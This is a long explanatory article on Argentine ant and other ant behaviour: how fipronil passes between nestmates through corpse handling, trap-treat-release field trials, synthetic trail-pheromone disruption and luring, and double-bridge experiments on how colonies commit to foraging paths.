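The distance between the poisoned corpses and the nest mattered less than one might expect, probably because the ants moved the corpses. About 87% of the dead lay near the nest even when the poisoned corpses had started out on the other side of the bridge. Choe and Rust observed natural refuse piles three to five metres from nest entrances. They could not tell how many of the new victims had died near the nest and how many had been carried there by other ants.

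Carrying away the dead protects the colony from disease. Kesäniemi, Koskimäki and Jurvansuu (2019), in *Corpse management of the invasive Argentine ant inhibits growth of pathogenic fungi*, found that the ants put corpses in the same places as their faeces and treat the corpses with a gland secretion that slows or stops mould. Corpses left alone grew fungus after an average of three days. Corpses kept with living ants grew none until the researchers removed the ants on the sixth day, and fungus then appeared within a day. Ants therefore have reason to keep returning to a corpse, and each visit to a poisoned one is another chance to pick up a dose. Kesäniemi and colleagues also noticed that ants stopped piling up corpses when they were starving or had eaten the nerve poison imidacloprid. A poison that leaves workers too ill to handle corpses may therefore fail to spread this way.

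Ants can also pick up the poison from a corpse without carrying it. Gochnour, Suiter and colleagues (2018), in *Use of an Argentine Ant, Linepithema humile, Semiochemical*, soaked tiny paper wicks in a solvent that had washed the smell off dead ants. They put 30 wicks or corpses, most of them sprayed with fipronil, in front of about 300 workers. The poison didn't deter the ants, which within an hour had removed 86% to 99% of the corpses and scented wicks, but at most 6% of the unscented wicks.

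Carrying was apparently not essential, since the scented wicks did not kill far more ants than the unscented ones. At the highest dose, 44% of the ants with scented wicks had died after three days, compared with 52% of those with unscented wicks and 85% of those with real corpses. Ants evidently picked up a good deal of fipronil just by touching or inspecting an object. Paper may release the poison less readily than an ant's body does, which would explain why corpses killed so many more ants than either kind of wick.

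A poisoned ant can kill others after her own death, and so can her victims. In *Trap–treat–release* (Buczkowski 2019), one sprayed carpenter ant killed all 50 workers in her group within three days. Buczkowski then moved 20 of the dead to a new group of 50, and 90% of the new group died within four days. Corpses of ants killed by freezing caused no such losses. The poison on the first ant therefore killed about 95 others in two rounds. Each further round starts with less poison, because each corpse carries only a fraction of the first ant's load, and the spread ends when the corpses no longer carry enough to kill the ants that handle them.

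### Why other insecticides stayed on the first ant

Fipronil seems to spread among ants much better than most contact insecticides. Choe and Rust tested eight commercial and experimental products by letting ten ants walk on treated sand for a minute, then adding them alive to a colony. The colonies averaged 266 ants. After a week, an average of 139 ants had died with fipronil at 40 parts per million and 103 at 20 parts per million, compared with 18 in colonies that received untreated ants. None of the other seven products killed significantly more ants than died in the untreated colonies, at any strength tested. Fipronil also failed at 10 parts per million, presumably because the donor ants picked up too little in one minute.

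The failures include thiamethoxam and indoxacarb, though both can kill whole groups of ants as baits, so a poison that spreads well in shared food may still spread poorly by touch.

Choe and Rust give three possible reasons for fipronil's success. It doesn't repel ants, it kills at tiny doses on contact, and it has a moderate affinity for fat. The last property might matter because a poison has to stick to the wax on one ant's body and then come off on another's. Chemists measure this affinity by how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. Fipronil becomes about 10,000 times as concentrated in the octanol as in the water. For bifenthrin, a fast-acting insecticide, the ratio is about a million, while thiamethoxam is slightly more concentrated in the water. But indoxacarb's ratio is only about five times fipronil's, and it transferred poorly, so fat affinity can't be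 the whole explanation.

The proportion of donors matters too. *The Effect of Botanical Pesticides Azadirachtin, Celangulin, and Veratramine Exposure* describes an experiment in which bifenthrin killed 95% of the untreated fire ants, but one ant in five was a donor, compared with about one in 27 in Choe and Rust's colonies. Choe and Rust's result is best read as a failure of a few briefly exposed ants to transfer enough poison.

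Some social insects handle poisoned corpses differently from ants. *The Impact of Termiticides on Termite Corpse Management* reports that termites walled off nestmates killed by bifenthrin instead of retrieving them, and were slow to retrieve those killed by fipronil. Either response should limit the spread of poison from the dead.

### Ten thousand treated ants on each plot

Buczkowski and Wossler ran their field trial in a South African nature reserve, in shrubland that Argentine ants had invaded. They marked out plots of 10 by 10 metres, at least 25 metres apart. They estimated the number of ants in each plot by laying 16 cards baited with tuna and corn syrup in a cross through it and counting the Argentine ants on the cards an hour later.

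They collected ants elsewhere in the reserve, sprayed them with fipronil and tipped about 10,000 of them (five grams) into the middle of each of six plots. Four control plots received ants sprayed with water. One day later, the number of ants on the cards in the treated plots had fallen by an average of 91%. It remained significantly lower than in the control plots at every count until the trial ended on day 21.

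The 10,000 donors carried 78 nanograms of fipronil each, less than a milligram in total. Spraying the whole plot at the usual rate of 40 millilitres per square metre would have taken about 2.4 grams, some 3,000 times as much. The smaller amount is the method's main attraction for a nature reserve, where insecticide on the ground would also reach other animals.

If each donor had killed 307 ants, as in the laboratory, about three million ants would have died on each plot. Nobody knows how close the trial came to that, because Buczkowski and Wossler could not count the population. The nests were underground or inside logs, and the ants often moved them. The donors disappeared into the ground soon after their release. An ant that walks two centimetres a second can cover more than 100 metres in two hours, so some donors may have left the plot and died elsewhere.

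The bait cards measure how many workers come to food at 16 points within an hour. The control plots make it unlikely that weather or the release itself caused the fall in numbers, and the donors' own deaths can't explain it because they came from outside. Something clearly happened to the resident foragers, but the cards can't show whether they died or stopped leaving the nest. Nor do the cards directly measure effects on brood or queens.

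Buczkowski and Wossler did not dig up nests to look for queens, a serious gap because the species has so many queens. In the bait experiment by Hooper-Bui and colleagues, live queens carried less fipronil for their weight than live workers. Queens may also get a smaller share of a poison that spreads by touch, though nobody measured this on the plots. Three weeks is too short to rule out recovery, since ant numbers can take two months to return after baiting.

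Buczkowski and Wossler propose spraying brood instead of workers, because ants quickly carry exposed brood down into the nest, close to the queens. They also suggest releasing treated workers from a hostile supercolony, because several residents would attack each intruder at once and all of them would touch the poison.

### Trap, treat and release

The South African trial used ants from elsewhere. Buczkowski's method, *trap–treat–release*, uses a colony's own foragers because they know the way home. They are caught, sprayed and released. Buczkowski tried it on black carpenter ants, a large species that nests in trees, on the campus of Purdue University in Indiana.

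He counted the ants on and around each tree by torchlight, brushed three times that number into a box, sprayed them in the laboratory and put them back at the foot of the tree within an hour. For eight colonies that each lived in a single tree, he treated an average of 182 ants per colony. Average counts fell by 69% after one day and 97% after seven. He saw no ants on any of the eight trees after 14 or 28 days, while counts on untreated trees rose by 54% over the four weeks.

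The deaths of the treated ants, which were themselves foragers, explain part of the early fall without horizontal transfer. The empty trees four weeks later are better evidence of transfer, because a carpenter ant colony in a city tree typically has 8,000 to 12,000 workers, enough to replace 182 foragers many times over. Even so, Buczkowski warns that a count of zero doesn't prove the whole colony is dead.

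He also calculates that 182 donors could kill 9,100 ants if each killed 50, as in the laboratory. He takes the match between this figure and the usual colony size as support for his field result. The support is weak because all 50 ants available in the laboratory died, so the true limit per donor was probably higher, and because he did not know how many ants lived in each tree.

Another eight colonies each occupied two trees, and he released treated workers only at the main one. Activity there fell to zero within two weeks. On the second tree, it had fallen by 93% after four weeks, and three of the eight colonies still had visible ants there. The poison therefore travelled between nests, carried either by treated ants that moved to the second tree or by workers from the second tree that visited the first.

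*Catch and release* (Buczkowski, 2024) provides the missing check on queens, though for a wasp. The same method killed colonies of eastern yellowjackets, which nest in the ground. Buczkowski treated 35 workers from each of 12 colonies and released them about 15 metres from their nest. After five days no wasps were flying in or out. He then dug up all 12 nests and found one dead queen and an average of 543 dead or dying workers in each. He did not dig up the four control nests, so their queens can't be compared directly, but wasps continued to fly in and out of them as before.

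The dead yellowjackets carried about 82% of their fipronil on the outside of their bodies, which suggests that they got most of it by touch and little through shared food. This result doesn't establish what happens to Argentine ant queens, since a yellowjacket colony has only one queen to kill.

The poison also spread beyond the yellowjacket colonies. Pavement ants had entered some of the weakened nests to steal brood, and many of them were dead or sick when Buczkowski opened the nests. Other ants carried dead wasps home as food. Pest controllers in the state of Georgia already use the method against an invasive hornet. They catch hornets at beehives, spray them and let them fly back to their nests. Nobody has found these nests, so nobody can directly check whether the colonies die.

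## Synthetic trail scent used to disrupt or lure ants

People can exploit an ant colony's trails without waiting for ants to pass on a poison. They can flood an area with synthetic trail pheromone so that no path stands out, or put a small amount where they want the ants to go, such as on a bait or a patch of insecticide.

Trials on Argentine ants generally use (Z)-9-hexadecenal, which is easy to buy because it is also part of the sex pheromone of several moths. Choe and colleagues could not detect it in the ants' own trails, but they found that adding a tiny amount to a trail made more ants follow it. They drew S-shaped trails 17 centimetres long on paper and counted the ants that followed them to the end. Trails of dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, the two substances that the ants do lay, averaged 2.1 followers. Trails of (Z)-9-hexadecenal alone, at 0.7 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per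 centimetre, averaged 0.2, and trails with all three averaged 5.0.

### Why too much scent hides a trail

An ant can lose a trail that is too weak or too strong. Stringer, Corn and colleagues (2017), in *Thigmotaxis Mediates Trail Odour Disruption*, used scent from the rear part of the ants' bodies to draw lines on glass from a nest to sugar water, then filmed the ants from above. When the lines contained roughly 0.1 to 100 picograms of (Z)-9-hexadecenal per centimetre, more than 90% of the ants reached the food. At about 0.01 picograms only 20% did, and at about 0.001 the ants did not follow the line at all.

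To test stronger trails, Stringer and colleagues dipped cotton thread in synthetic scent and laid it on the glass. They scored how closely the ants' paths fitted a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. On thread with no scent, the ants scored 0.95, probably because they could follow it by touch. On thread with 374 picograms per centimetre, they scored 0.33, so too much scent was worse than none. According to a curve they fitted to their results, only half of the ants reach the food once the score drops to 0.85.

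One reason may be that, as Perna and colleagues found, Argentine ants steer by the difference in scent between their left and right sides relative to the total. With 30 units on one side and 10 on the other, the difference is half the total. If someone adds 1,000 units of background scent to both sides, the difference is still 20 units but only about 1% of the total, so the ant should hardly turn, even though the trail is still there.

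Another possible reason is that the antennae saturate. When the scent is strong enough, the sense cells in both antennae respond as strongly as they can, so both give the same signal even if there is more scent on one side. This might explain why some of Stringer's ants walked a centimetre or two beside a strong trail instead of on it, since the scent there may have been weak enough for them to compare left with right. Stringer and colleagues inferred this from the ants' paths, not from recordings of their antennae.

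In *Argentine ant trail pheromone disruption is mediated by trail concentration*, Suckling, Stringer and Corn (2011) measured how much extra scent it takes to disrupt a trail. They drew trails of 1 or 100 picograms per centimetre and added a shorter line of scent 1.5 centimetres upwind, at strengths from 1 to 100,000 picograms per centimetre. Disruption required about 100 times as much scent upwind as in the trail, whether the trail was weak or strong. This figure is approximate because they increased the dose in tenfold steps.

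This result fits masking better than saturation. The amount of upwind scent needed to disrupt a trail rose in proportion to the trail's strength, as expected if ants compare relative differences. If the antennae had a fixed limit, about the same amount should have disrupted both trails. Saturation may still matter at higher concentrations.

The result also means that flooding should work best on new or weak trails, such as those at the edge of an invasion, and worst where there are many ants, because their trails are strongest there.

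Physical edges may help ants follow a trail despite competing scent. Stringer and colleagues laid a thread along a weak trail that ran beside a much stronger line of scent. At the highest dose, the ants scored about 0.5 with the thread and 0.3 without it, but the difference was not clearly statistically significant, and the thread did not increase the number of ants that reached the food. Argentine ants often walk along edges, so flooding may still be harder around buildings than on open ground.

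### Sprayed plots in Hawaii

In 2008, a team led by the New Zealand entomologist Max Suckling filmed Argentine ants before and after placing a source of (Z)-9-hexadecenal near their trails. Within seconds, the ants stopped moving in the same direction. Their numbers in the treated area grew, apparently because new ants arrived faster than others found their way out. The team also tried the scent outdoors, on wax-coated sand, but it disrupted trails in four-square-metre plots for only about a day.

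*Trail Pheromone Disruption of Argentine Ant Trail Formation and Foraging* (Suckling, Peck and colleagues, 2010) describes a larger trial in Hawai'i Volcanoes National Park. The researchers sealed the scent in microscopic capsules that release it slowly. They sprayed about 15 grams of pheromone on each of four 400-square-metre plots and left four others untreated. At each visit they set out five cards baited with tuna and corn syrup in the middle of every plot, two where the ants already had good trails and three in new, random places.

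Trails to the cards were significantly rarer on the sprayed plots for up to 14 days, but by day 21 they were about as common as before the treatment. The number of ants on the cards recovered sooner than the trails, so some ants were finding the food without a visible trail. The scent had less effect at the two fixed places than at the random ones. The ants may have learned where the fixed baits were, or used the smell of the food or another pheromone to find them.

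The treated area has to be fairly large to keep ants from reaching food. When Suckling and colleagues surrounded baits with sprayed squares of paper 21.5 centimetres wide, no dose significantly reduced the number of ants that came to feed. The ants had to cross only about six centimetres of scented ground, which they could do by chance.

The capsules can last much longer than 14 days. Suckling and colleagues sprayed paper discs with them, stored the discs indoors and periodically held them beside a busy trail on a wall. Based on the fitted line, the discs reduced traffic by about 73% at first and 43% after 59 days. The two tests measured different things, but the difference in duration suggests that sun, wind and rain shorten the effect considerably.

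### Fewer foragers without a smaller colony

When fewer ants come to baits, the colony may have shrunk, or the ants may just be unable to find the food. Nishisue, Sunamura and colleagues (2010), in *Long-Term Field Trial to Control the Invasive Argentine Ant*, tested these explanations in house gardens in Japan. They kept pheromone dispensers in 100-square-metre plots from April to November for two years, replacing the dispensers monthly, and used baits to measure foraging. They also temporarily removed the dispensers to see how many ants would come to the baits without the scent.

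Foraging was lower whenever the dispensers were present, but treated and untreated plots had similar numbers of foragers once they were gone. Two seasons of disruption therefore produced no detectable fall in the ant population, though ants from neighbouring gardens could have replaced any losses. Nishisue and colleagues thought that treating a larger part of the colony or using a stronger disruptant might still reduce the population.

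Researchers in Japan then combined the scent with poison bait in another year-long trial on plots of the same size. Ant populations on plots that received scent or bait alone remained similar to those on untreated plots. Only the combination kept the ants at or below their initial numbers. The bait probably killed ants already on the plot while the scent made it harder for others to move in. The same strategy eliminated Argentine ants from most of a 6.7-hectare infestation at the port of Yokohama.

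The strongest evidence that scent alone can harm a colony comes from a New Zealand vineyard, where Argentine ants protect mealybugs in return for their sugary honeydew. Mealybugs suck sap and can spread a virus among the vines. *The Long-Term Effects of Reduced Competitive Ability on Foraging Success* (Westermann, Bell and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that disrupted the ants' trails there for about two months. *The influence of semiochemicals on the co-occurrence patterns of a global invader* (Westermann, 2015) gives details of this trial and a smaller one the year before.

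In the smaller trial, a dispenser near the ground reduced the number of ants in a vine's canopy, but one in the canopy did not. Using both did not reduce the number further. An ant that has already reached the trunk may be able to follow the plant itself.

In the main trial, Westermann ran plastic rope filled with (Z)-9-hexadecenal along the irrigation lines, five to ten centimetres above the ground. Four plots of 896 square metres received 448 metres of rope each, and four others received none. In one-minute counts, the treated plots had 89% fewer ants on the vines. Drops of honey on the leaves there attracted 81% fewer ants within an hour. Some ants climbed 10 to 20 centimetres up a trunk, stopped, went back down and then tried again. Others ran in small circles.

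Westermann suggests that the disruption partly sustains itself. If fewer ants can follow a trail, fewer ants renew it, and the trail becomes even harder to follow. A scout that finds food also has no busy trail nearby from which to recruit helpers, so she may have to return to the nest for them.

At the end of the trial, Westermann dug up four nests in each plot and measured the body fat of 250 workers from each nest. Workers from the treated plots averaged 26 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of fat, 32% less than the 38 micrograms in workers from the untreated plots. He did not measure body fat before the trial, so some of the difference might have existed already. But the difference is consistent with the counts and suggests that the ants were bringing home less food. Less fat could eventually mean fewer new workers, though the trial did not measure brood production or colony size. Ants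 in the treated plots still had some fat, perhaps because they foraged outside the plots or kept sap-sucking insects on underground roots.

Competitors could make the loss of food more serious. Westermann, Suckling and Lester (2014), in *Disruption of Foraging by a Dominant Invasive Species*, found that three other ant species took more food from baits when synthetic scent disrupted the Argentine ants. The Argentine ants also became less aggressive. In Westermann's thesis, they behaved aggressively towards one of these species, *Ochetellus glaber*, in 18 of 29 observations without the scent and 12 of 35 at the highest dose. They may not have noticed the other ants, or may have had no trail to defend. No competitors came to the baits in the vineyard, so competition did not add to the loss of food there.

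### The cost of keeping an area flooded

Westermann estimated that rope for the vineyard treatment would cost about $2,500 per hectare before labour. Insecticide against the mealybugs costs about $120. The rope held nearly 1.9 kilograms of pheromone per hectare, five times the dose in Hawaii, but it had to last longer. Westermann concluded that the method was not yet economical for vineyards, though it might suit nature reserves, where insecticide would harm many other insects.

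The scent also has to cover the whole area continuously. Ant activity was back to half its normal level 2.4 metres beyond the last dispenser. Ants that reach clean air soon follow trails normally again, and the gardens in Japan showed no lasting effect once the dispensers were gone. Unlike fipronil, which a poisoned ant can carry home, the confusion does not spread to nestmates. Flooding can therefore disrupt thousands of ants at once but affect the rest of the colony only through a shortage of food.

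Fire ants respond similarly to an excess of their own trail pheromone, Z,E-α-farnesene. In a laboratory test, ants walking past a strong line of it took three times as long to find and remove food as ants on an undisturbed trail. About half never reached the food, whereas all the ants on the undisturbed trail did. A few could follow a weak trail again seconds after passing a source 550 times as strong. This recovery is a problem for pest controllers because a gust of clean air may be enough to restore the trail.

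For fire ants, most of the evidence comes from laboratories or partly controlled outdoor tests. The 2026 review *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant* states that the effect has not yet been systematically evaluated under complex field conditions. Pure Z,E-α-farnesene is difficult and expensive to make. The natural signal is also short-lived and works only over short distances, so disruption requires a formulation that releases scent for much longer than an ant's own trail does.

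### Small amounts that bring ants to bait or insecticide

A lure works by making one place smell stronger than its surroundings, which takes far less scent than flooding. In *Argentine Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Trail Pheromone Enhances Consumption of Liquid Sucrose Solution*, Greenberg and Klotz (2000) offered laboratory colonies two drops of sugar water side by side, one mixed with (Z)-9-hexadecenal. At the best dose, 0.2 micrograms, over 150% more ants fed at the scented drop than at the plain one. At ten times that dose, the difference was no longer significant.

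Greenberg and Klotz then taped pairs of vials to trees in a California citrus grove and put one microgram of scent on one lid in each pair. The ants drank 29% more from the scented vials than from the plain ones over four hours, and 33% more over 24 hours. The scent cost about $16 for 100 milligrams, or a small fraction of a cent per vial. But the vials in each pair were next to each other, so the scent may have drawn some ants away from the plain vial instead of increasing the total amount they drank.

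In a more practical test, Kevin Welzel and Dong-Hwan Choe of the University of California, Riverside, added (Z)-9-hexadecenal to a commercial insecticide gel used around houses. Ant activity fell by 74% after four weeks with the scented gel and 42% with the same gel unscented, according to the trade magazine PCT. Welzel says the scented gel worked better because the gel had no smell of its own, so the scent helped ants find it quickly and eat more of it.

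Trail scent has been less useful in baits for leafcutter ants. Greenberg and Klotz describe earlier field tests on three species in which the scent increased bait collection in only one trial, and not consistently. It made less difference when the bait already contained an attractant such as sugar. In another study, leafcutters moved more scented particles than plain ones but took most of them somewhere other than the nest, so a lure can attract ants without getting the poison into the colony.

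Insecticide sprays are simpler because ants only have to walk on the treated surface. In *Pheromone-Assisted Techniques to Improve the Efficacy of Insecticide Sprays Against Linepithema humile*, Choe, Tsai and colleagues (2014) added (Z)-9-hexadecenal to two insecticides, fipronil and bifenthrin. The scented sprays killed 57% to 142% more ants in laboratory colonies than the same sprays without the scent.

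Choe and Kathleen Campbell described the fipronil tests in PCT in 2014. They gave colonies of about 730 ants a nest and sugar water at one end of a box and sprayed a circle 25 centimetres wide at the other end, where ants had little reason to go without the scent. After a week, fipronil at one-sixth of the label strength had killed many more ants with the scent than without it, while only 66 ants had died in colonies that received the scent alone. The extra deaths therefore came from greater contact with the fipronil, not from the pheromone itself.

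In summer 2013, Choe and Campbell also sprayed the foundations of houses in Riverside with full-strength fipronil, with or without the scent. They estimated foraging from how much sugar water ants drank at ten points around each house. After two weeks, foraging had fallen by 84% to 98% at houses with the scented spray and by 48% to 86% at those with the plain one. The difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. After eight weeks, the averages were still far apart, but results varied widely between houses, and one of the five with plain spray showed no reduction.

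The table compares each treatment with the same treatment without trail scent.

| Treatment | Measure | Without scent | With scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water in a citrus grove | Consumption over 4 hours | 0.58 ml per hour | 0.75 ml per hour |
| Insecticide gel around houses | Fall in ant activity after 4 weeks | 42% | 74% |
| Fipronil spray in the laboratory | Dead ants after 7 days | 291 | 458 |
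| Fipronil spray around houses | Fall in foraging after 8 weeks | 17% | 42% |

The scented sprays and gel could reduce the amount of insecticide needed, but this may depend on how fresh the scent is. Choe and Campbell warn that sunlight and heat can break the scent down, and that it might not last through long storage if mixed with insecticide. They suggest selling the two separately and mixing them just before use. In a spray, the scent matters mainly at the beginning, when the insecticide is also freshest. In early observations, ants stayed on the treated surface for up to ten minutes, which gave them more time to pick up a dose.

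Choe, Tay and colleagues (2021) later tested the scented spray as part of a full treatment plan in *Development and Demonstration of Low-Impact IPM Strategy to Control Argentine Ants*. They sprayed around homes once, then followed up with bait in a biodegradable gel. They compared this plan with other complete plans, so the trial can't show how much the scent contributed.

The 2026 review reports that fire ant workers found bait sooner when it contained added trail or alarm pheromones, and that low doses worked well. But colonies differ in their preferences, and the scents have to remain stable outdoors. Pest controllers could also use scented food without poison to detect new infestations early.

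### Animals that follow ant trails

Some animals exploit ant trails without laying any scent themselves. In Central America, the turtle ant *Cephalotes maculatus* follows the trails of another ant, *Azteca trigona*, to the other ant's food. Texas blind snakes, which eat ant brood, can follow the trails of army ants. The trail-laying ants cannot hide the scent from these animals without also hiding it from their own nestmates.

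The parasitic fly *Pseudacteon tricuspis* finds fire ants by a different scent, the alarm pheromone that the ants release to warn nestmates. According to *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant*, workers freeze or flee when they detect such flies, and foraging can fall by half or more.

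## Colonies that stay on the poorer path

A colony can also end up on a bad route without outside interference. Because of positive feedback, the first path a colony uses can keep most of the traffic even after a better one opens. Experiments on Argentine ants in the 1980s showed how strong this effect can be.

### Two branches to the same food

A *double bridge* is a path between a nest and food that splits into two branches, which then rejoin. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, gave laboratory colonies a bridge with two such loops in a row. Both branches left each fork at the same angle, so neither lay straighter ahead. The short branch was on opposite sides in the two loops, so that a general drift to the left or right would not look like a preference for the shorter path. *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging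 collective* (Manoj and Prasath, 2026) lists the results.

When the branches were equally long, the ants concentrated on one of them in each trial. The choice was a matter of chance, with 12 of the 26 trials going one way and 14 the other. When one branch was 1.4 times as long as the other, the ants concentrated on the short one in 15 of 18 trials. When it was twice as long, they did so in all 14 trials, and in 11 of those the short branch had more than 80% of the traffic. The preference became visible within four to eight minutes.

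This happens without any ant comparing the two lengths. Argentine ants mark the ground on the way out and on the way back. If an ant needs 20 seconds to cross the short branch and 40 seconds to cross the long one, the first ants on the short branch reach the far fork 20 seconds before the others. During those 20 seconds, ants coming the other way find fresh scent only on the short branch, so more of them take it and mark it in turn.

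In another set of trials, the colonies had only the long branch for the first 30 minutes. Goss and colleagues then added a branch half as long and measured the traffic 20 to 30 minutes later. Only 2 of the 18 colonies had switched to the short branch, whereas colonies that had both branches from the start had chosen it every time.

### How a small lead grows

Goss and colleagues described the choice at a fork with this formula:

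P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. A and B are the amounts of scent on the two branches, counted in marks, one for each ant that has passed. The constant k represents the attraction of an unmarked branch. The larger k is, the more marks it takes to influence the ants. The exponent n determines how sharply they respond to a difference in scent between the branches.

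Goss and colleagues used k = 20 and n = 2. With these values, the first mark hardly matters, since one mark on A and none on B gives A a 52% chance. With 30 marks on A and 10 on B, the probability is 50² / (50² + 30²), or about 74%. With 100 marks on A and 10 on B, it is 120² / (120² + 30²), or about 94%.

If n were 1, marks of 30 and 10 would give branch A a probability of 50 / (50 + 30), or 62.5%. The exponent matters more as further ants arrive. Suppose another 100 ants pass the fork, divide in these proportions and leave one mark each. With n = 1, branch A then has 92.5 marks on average and B has 47.5, so the probability stays at 62.5%. With n = 2, it rises from 74% to about 83%, and after another 100 ants to about 89%. In this model, a small lead turns into a lasting commitment only if n is greater than 1.

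The same arithmetic shows why a late shortcut fails. If the long branch has 500 marks when the short one opens, only about one ant in 680 will try the short one. Each ant that takes it leaves a mark, but hundreds of others are renewing the trail on the long branch.

The formula is a simplification, and some evidence doesn't fit it. It gives branch A 74% for marks of 30 and 10 but 88% for marks of 300 and 100, whereas Perna and colleagues found that Argentine ants turn equally sharply in both cases because they respond to the ratio. *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants* also reports evidence that favours ratios. Colonies split more evenly between food sources when the food was better, even though more ants were feeding and probably laying scent. The formula would suggest the opposite. If ants respond to ratios, a single ant's mark makes a large difference on a weak trail and a small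 one on a strong trail, so heavy marking on both branches could keep the split more even.

Manoj and Prasath propose a different mechanism, in which each branch acts like an electrical resistor and becomes a better conductor as ants mark it. When the branches are equal, a colony in this model commits to one only if ants mark both on the way out and on the way back. The model explains the late shortcut less well. With the settings they report, a colony stays on the longer branch only if it is at most about 1.5% longer, while the real colonies stayed on one that was twice as long.

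### Sweeter food that arrives late

Colonies can fail to switch to better food, just as they can fail to switch to a shorter path. In *Le recrutement de masse*, Beckers, Deneubourg and Pasteels let colonies of five species start feeding on a weak sugar solution, then offered them one ten times as strong. In *Du recrutement alimentaire aux décisions collectives*, De Biseau, Deneubourg and Pasteels (1991) tested one of these species, *Myrmica sabuleti*, further, sometimes with a second solution only twice as strong as the first. They also compared their results with earlier work on two other species. The table shows how the colonies responded to the stronger solution.

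| Species | How foragers bring others to food | Second source 10 times as strong | Second source twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetramorium* pavement ants | Lead small groups, then use a trail | Switched | Switched |
| *Myrmica sabuleti* | Trail, possibly with leaders | Switched | Stayed |
| Black garden ant (*Lasius niger*) | Trail | Stayed | Stayed |
| Argentine ant | Trail | Stayed | Not reported |
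| *Leptothorax unifasciatus* | Lead one nestmate at a time | Used both equally | Not reported |

The black garden ants noticed the difference between the two solutions, and mostly used the stronger one when both were available from the start. When the stronger one was introduced later, some ants still found it and laid a trail to it. But that trail was too weak to compete, and recruits leaving the nest followed the established trail to the poorer food.

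Beckers and colleagues attribute the pavement ants' flexibility to their leaders. A pavement ant that has found food can guide a group of nestmates there from memory, regardless of the existing trail. The first groups set out about 10 minutes after the stronger solution appeared. As more ants learned the location of the stronger solution, a scent trail replaced the leaders.

This explanation may not work for *Myrmica sabuleti*. Beckers and colleagues list it among the species with leaders, but de Biseau and colleagues write that it has no leaders and relies on a trail. They suggest that these ants lay much more scent for a strong solution than for a very weak one, but only slightly more than for one half as strong. In a simulation, this was enough to reproduce both the switch and the failure to switch. However, they had not measured the scent, and their experimental results rest on three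 trials per combination.

Staying with the first source can sometimes be the right choice. Many ants feed on honeydew from aphids, which can stay in one place for a long time. Beckers and colleagues argue that a strong commitment suits such food because the colony can send many workers to it. A few of the black garden ants also kept visiting the better source, so the colony could turn to it if the first one ran out.

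### How colonies get off a bad path

Black garden ants can switch to another feeding place within minutes if the first is crowded. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* describes a test on six colonies of 2,400 to 4,700 workers. The ants drank sugar water through small holes that each fit up to eight ants. Fifteen minutes after the ants began, the researchers added a second feeder with the same sugar water but three times as many holes.

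When the first feeder had one hole and the second had three, most ants were at the second within an average of 10 minutes. When the first had nine holes and the second had 27, most ants stayed at the first. They probably lost little by staying, since nine holes could serve 72 ants at a time and the sugar water was no sweeter at the second.

Crowding works because it sends away ants that have not fed. In a related test with two one-hole feeders, ants that left without a drink were about 3.2 times as likely as fed ants to walk to the other feeder instead of back to the nest. Crowding also kept the colony from favoring one of two identical feeders, so ants split almost equally between them when each had one hole. When each had nine or 27 holes, the feeder that was ahead after five minutes had more visitors over the whole two hours in 11 of 12 trials.

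Evaporation can't explain a switch within 10 minutes, because a black garden ant's trail remains detectable for about 45 minutes. In the researchers' simulation, a crowded colony switched even when the scent never evaporated. With normal evaporation, the second feeder had more ants than the first about three and a half minutes after it opened, but its trail became the stronger one more than four minutes later. Faster evaporation still sped up the switch. Evaporation helps most once ants have begun to abandon a trail, because ants on a busy trail replace the scent as it fades.

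The simulated ants that could not feed found the second feeder by wandering at random, and they were less likely to find it when it was farther away. Colonies of 500 foragers no longer switched to it when the feeders were about two metres apart.

Ants can also discover alternatives by mistake. *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* reports a test in which black garden ants came to a fork with trail scent on only one branch, and 336 of 570 ants (59%) took the marked branch. An ant that goes the wrong way usually wastes time, but she may find something better. According to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, Deneubourg and colleagues argued that there may be an ideal rate of error. A colony whose ants make too few mistakes rarely finds a better source, but too many mistakes prevent it from exploiting the one it has.

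The experiments on *Myrmica sabuleti* offer some support for the idea that ants that wander off the trail help the colony. De Biseau and colleagues offered colonies two identical sugar solutions at once. In three trials, 10 to 30 ants were already exploring the area, and the colony put 70% to 80% of its effort into one source. In the other three, 40 to 130 ants were exploring, and the colony used both sources about equally. Explorers are as likely to find one source as the other, so many of them together can offset the pull of the stronger trail. However, there were only six trials, and the researchers did not control how many ants were exploring, so something else could have caused the difference.

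Big-headed ants (*Pheidole megacephala*) may benefit from errors in a similar way. Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues argue in *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments* (2009) that random variation in the ants' choices helps their colonies respond when the food supply changes. The ants also seem to use two trail scents, a long-lasting one that attracts few nestmates and a shorter-lived one that attracts many. A colony can therefore send many ants to a rich source for a short time while keeping some scent on the paths it explored earlier.

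Cues from the path itself can also outweigh the trail. *Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants* describes tests in which black garden ants and *Myrmica rubra* could walk up one branch or down another to the same sugar solution. Colonies preferred the upward branch in about 90% of trials. When it became available 20 minutes after the downward one, they still moved to it in 72% of trials. Black garden ants can therefore leave their first trail even without crowding at the food.

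Black garden ants also find short paths differently from Argentine ants. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared several possible mechanisms and found that U-turns contributed much more to this than marking in both directions. An ant that makes a U-turn can correct her own choice before she reaches the end of the path, whereas the mechanism in the double bridge depends on which branch other ants mark first.

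Memory can help a pavement ant lead nestmates away from an established trail, but it can also bring foragers back to a poor source they already know. Beckers, Deneubourg and Pasteels thought memory kept *Leptothorax unifasciatus* from moving entirely to the stronger solution. Atlas of Science's *the memories of individual ants can make the whole colony less flexible* makes the same point about trail-laying ants. If most foragers remember the old source, they may keep visiting it and marking the route after a better source appears.

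Ants may partly compensate for unreliable memories by changing how much scent they lay. In *Ants adjust their pheromone deposition to a changing environment*, Czaczkes and Heinze (2015) made ants' memories of a food location less reliable. Ants on their way to the food laid less scent when they were about to take the wrong branch. If they took a wrong turn but eventually found the food, they laid more on the way home. Both responses make one ant's mistake less likely to grow into a trail.

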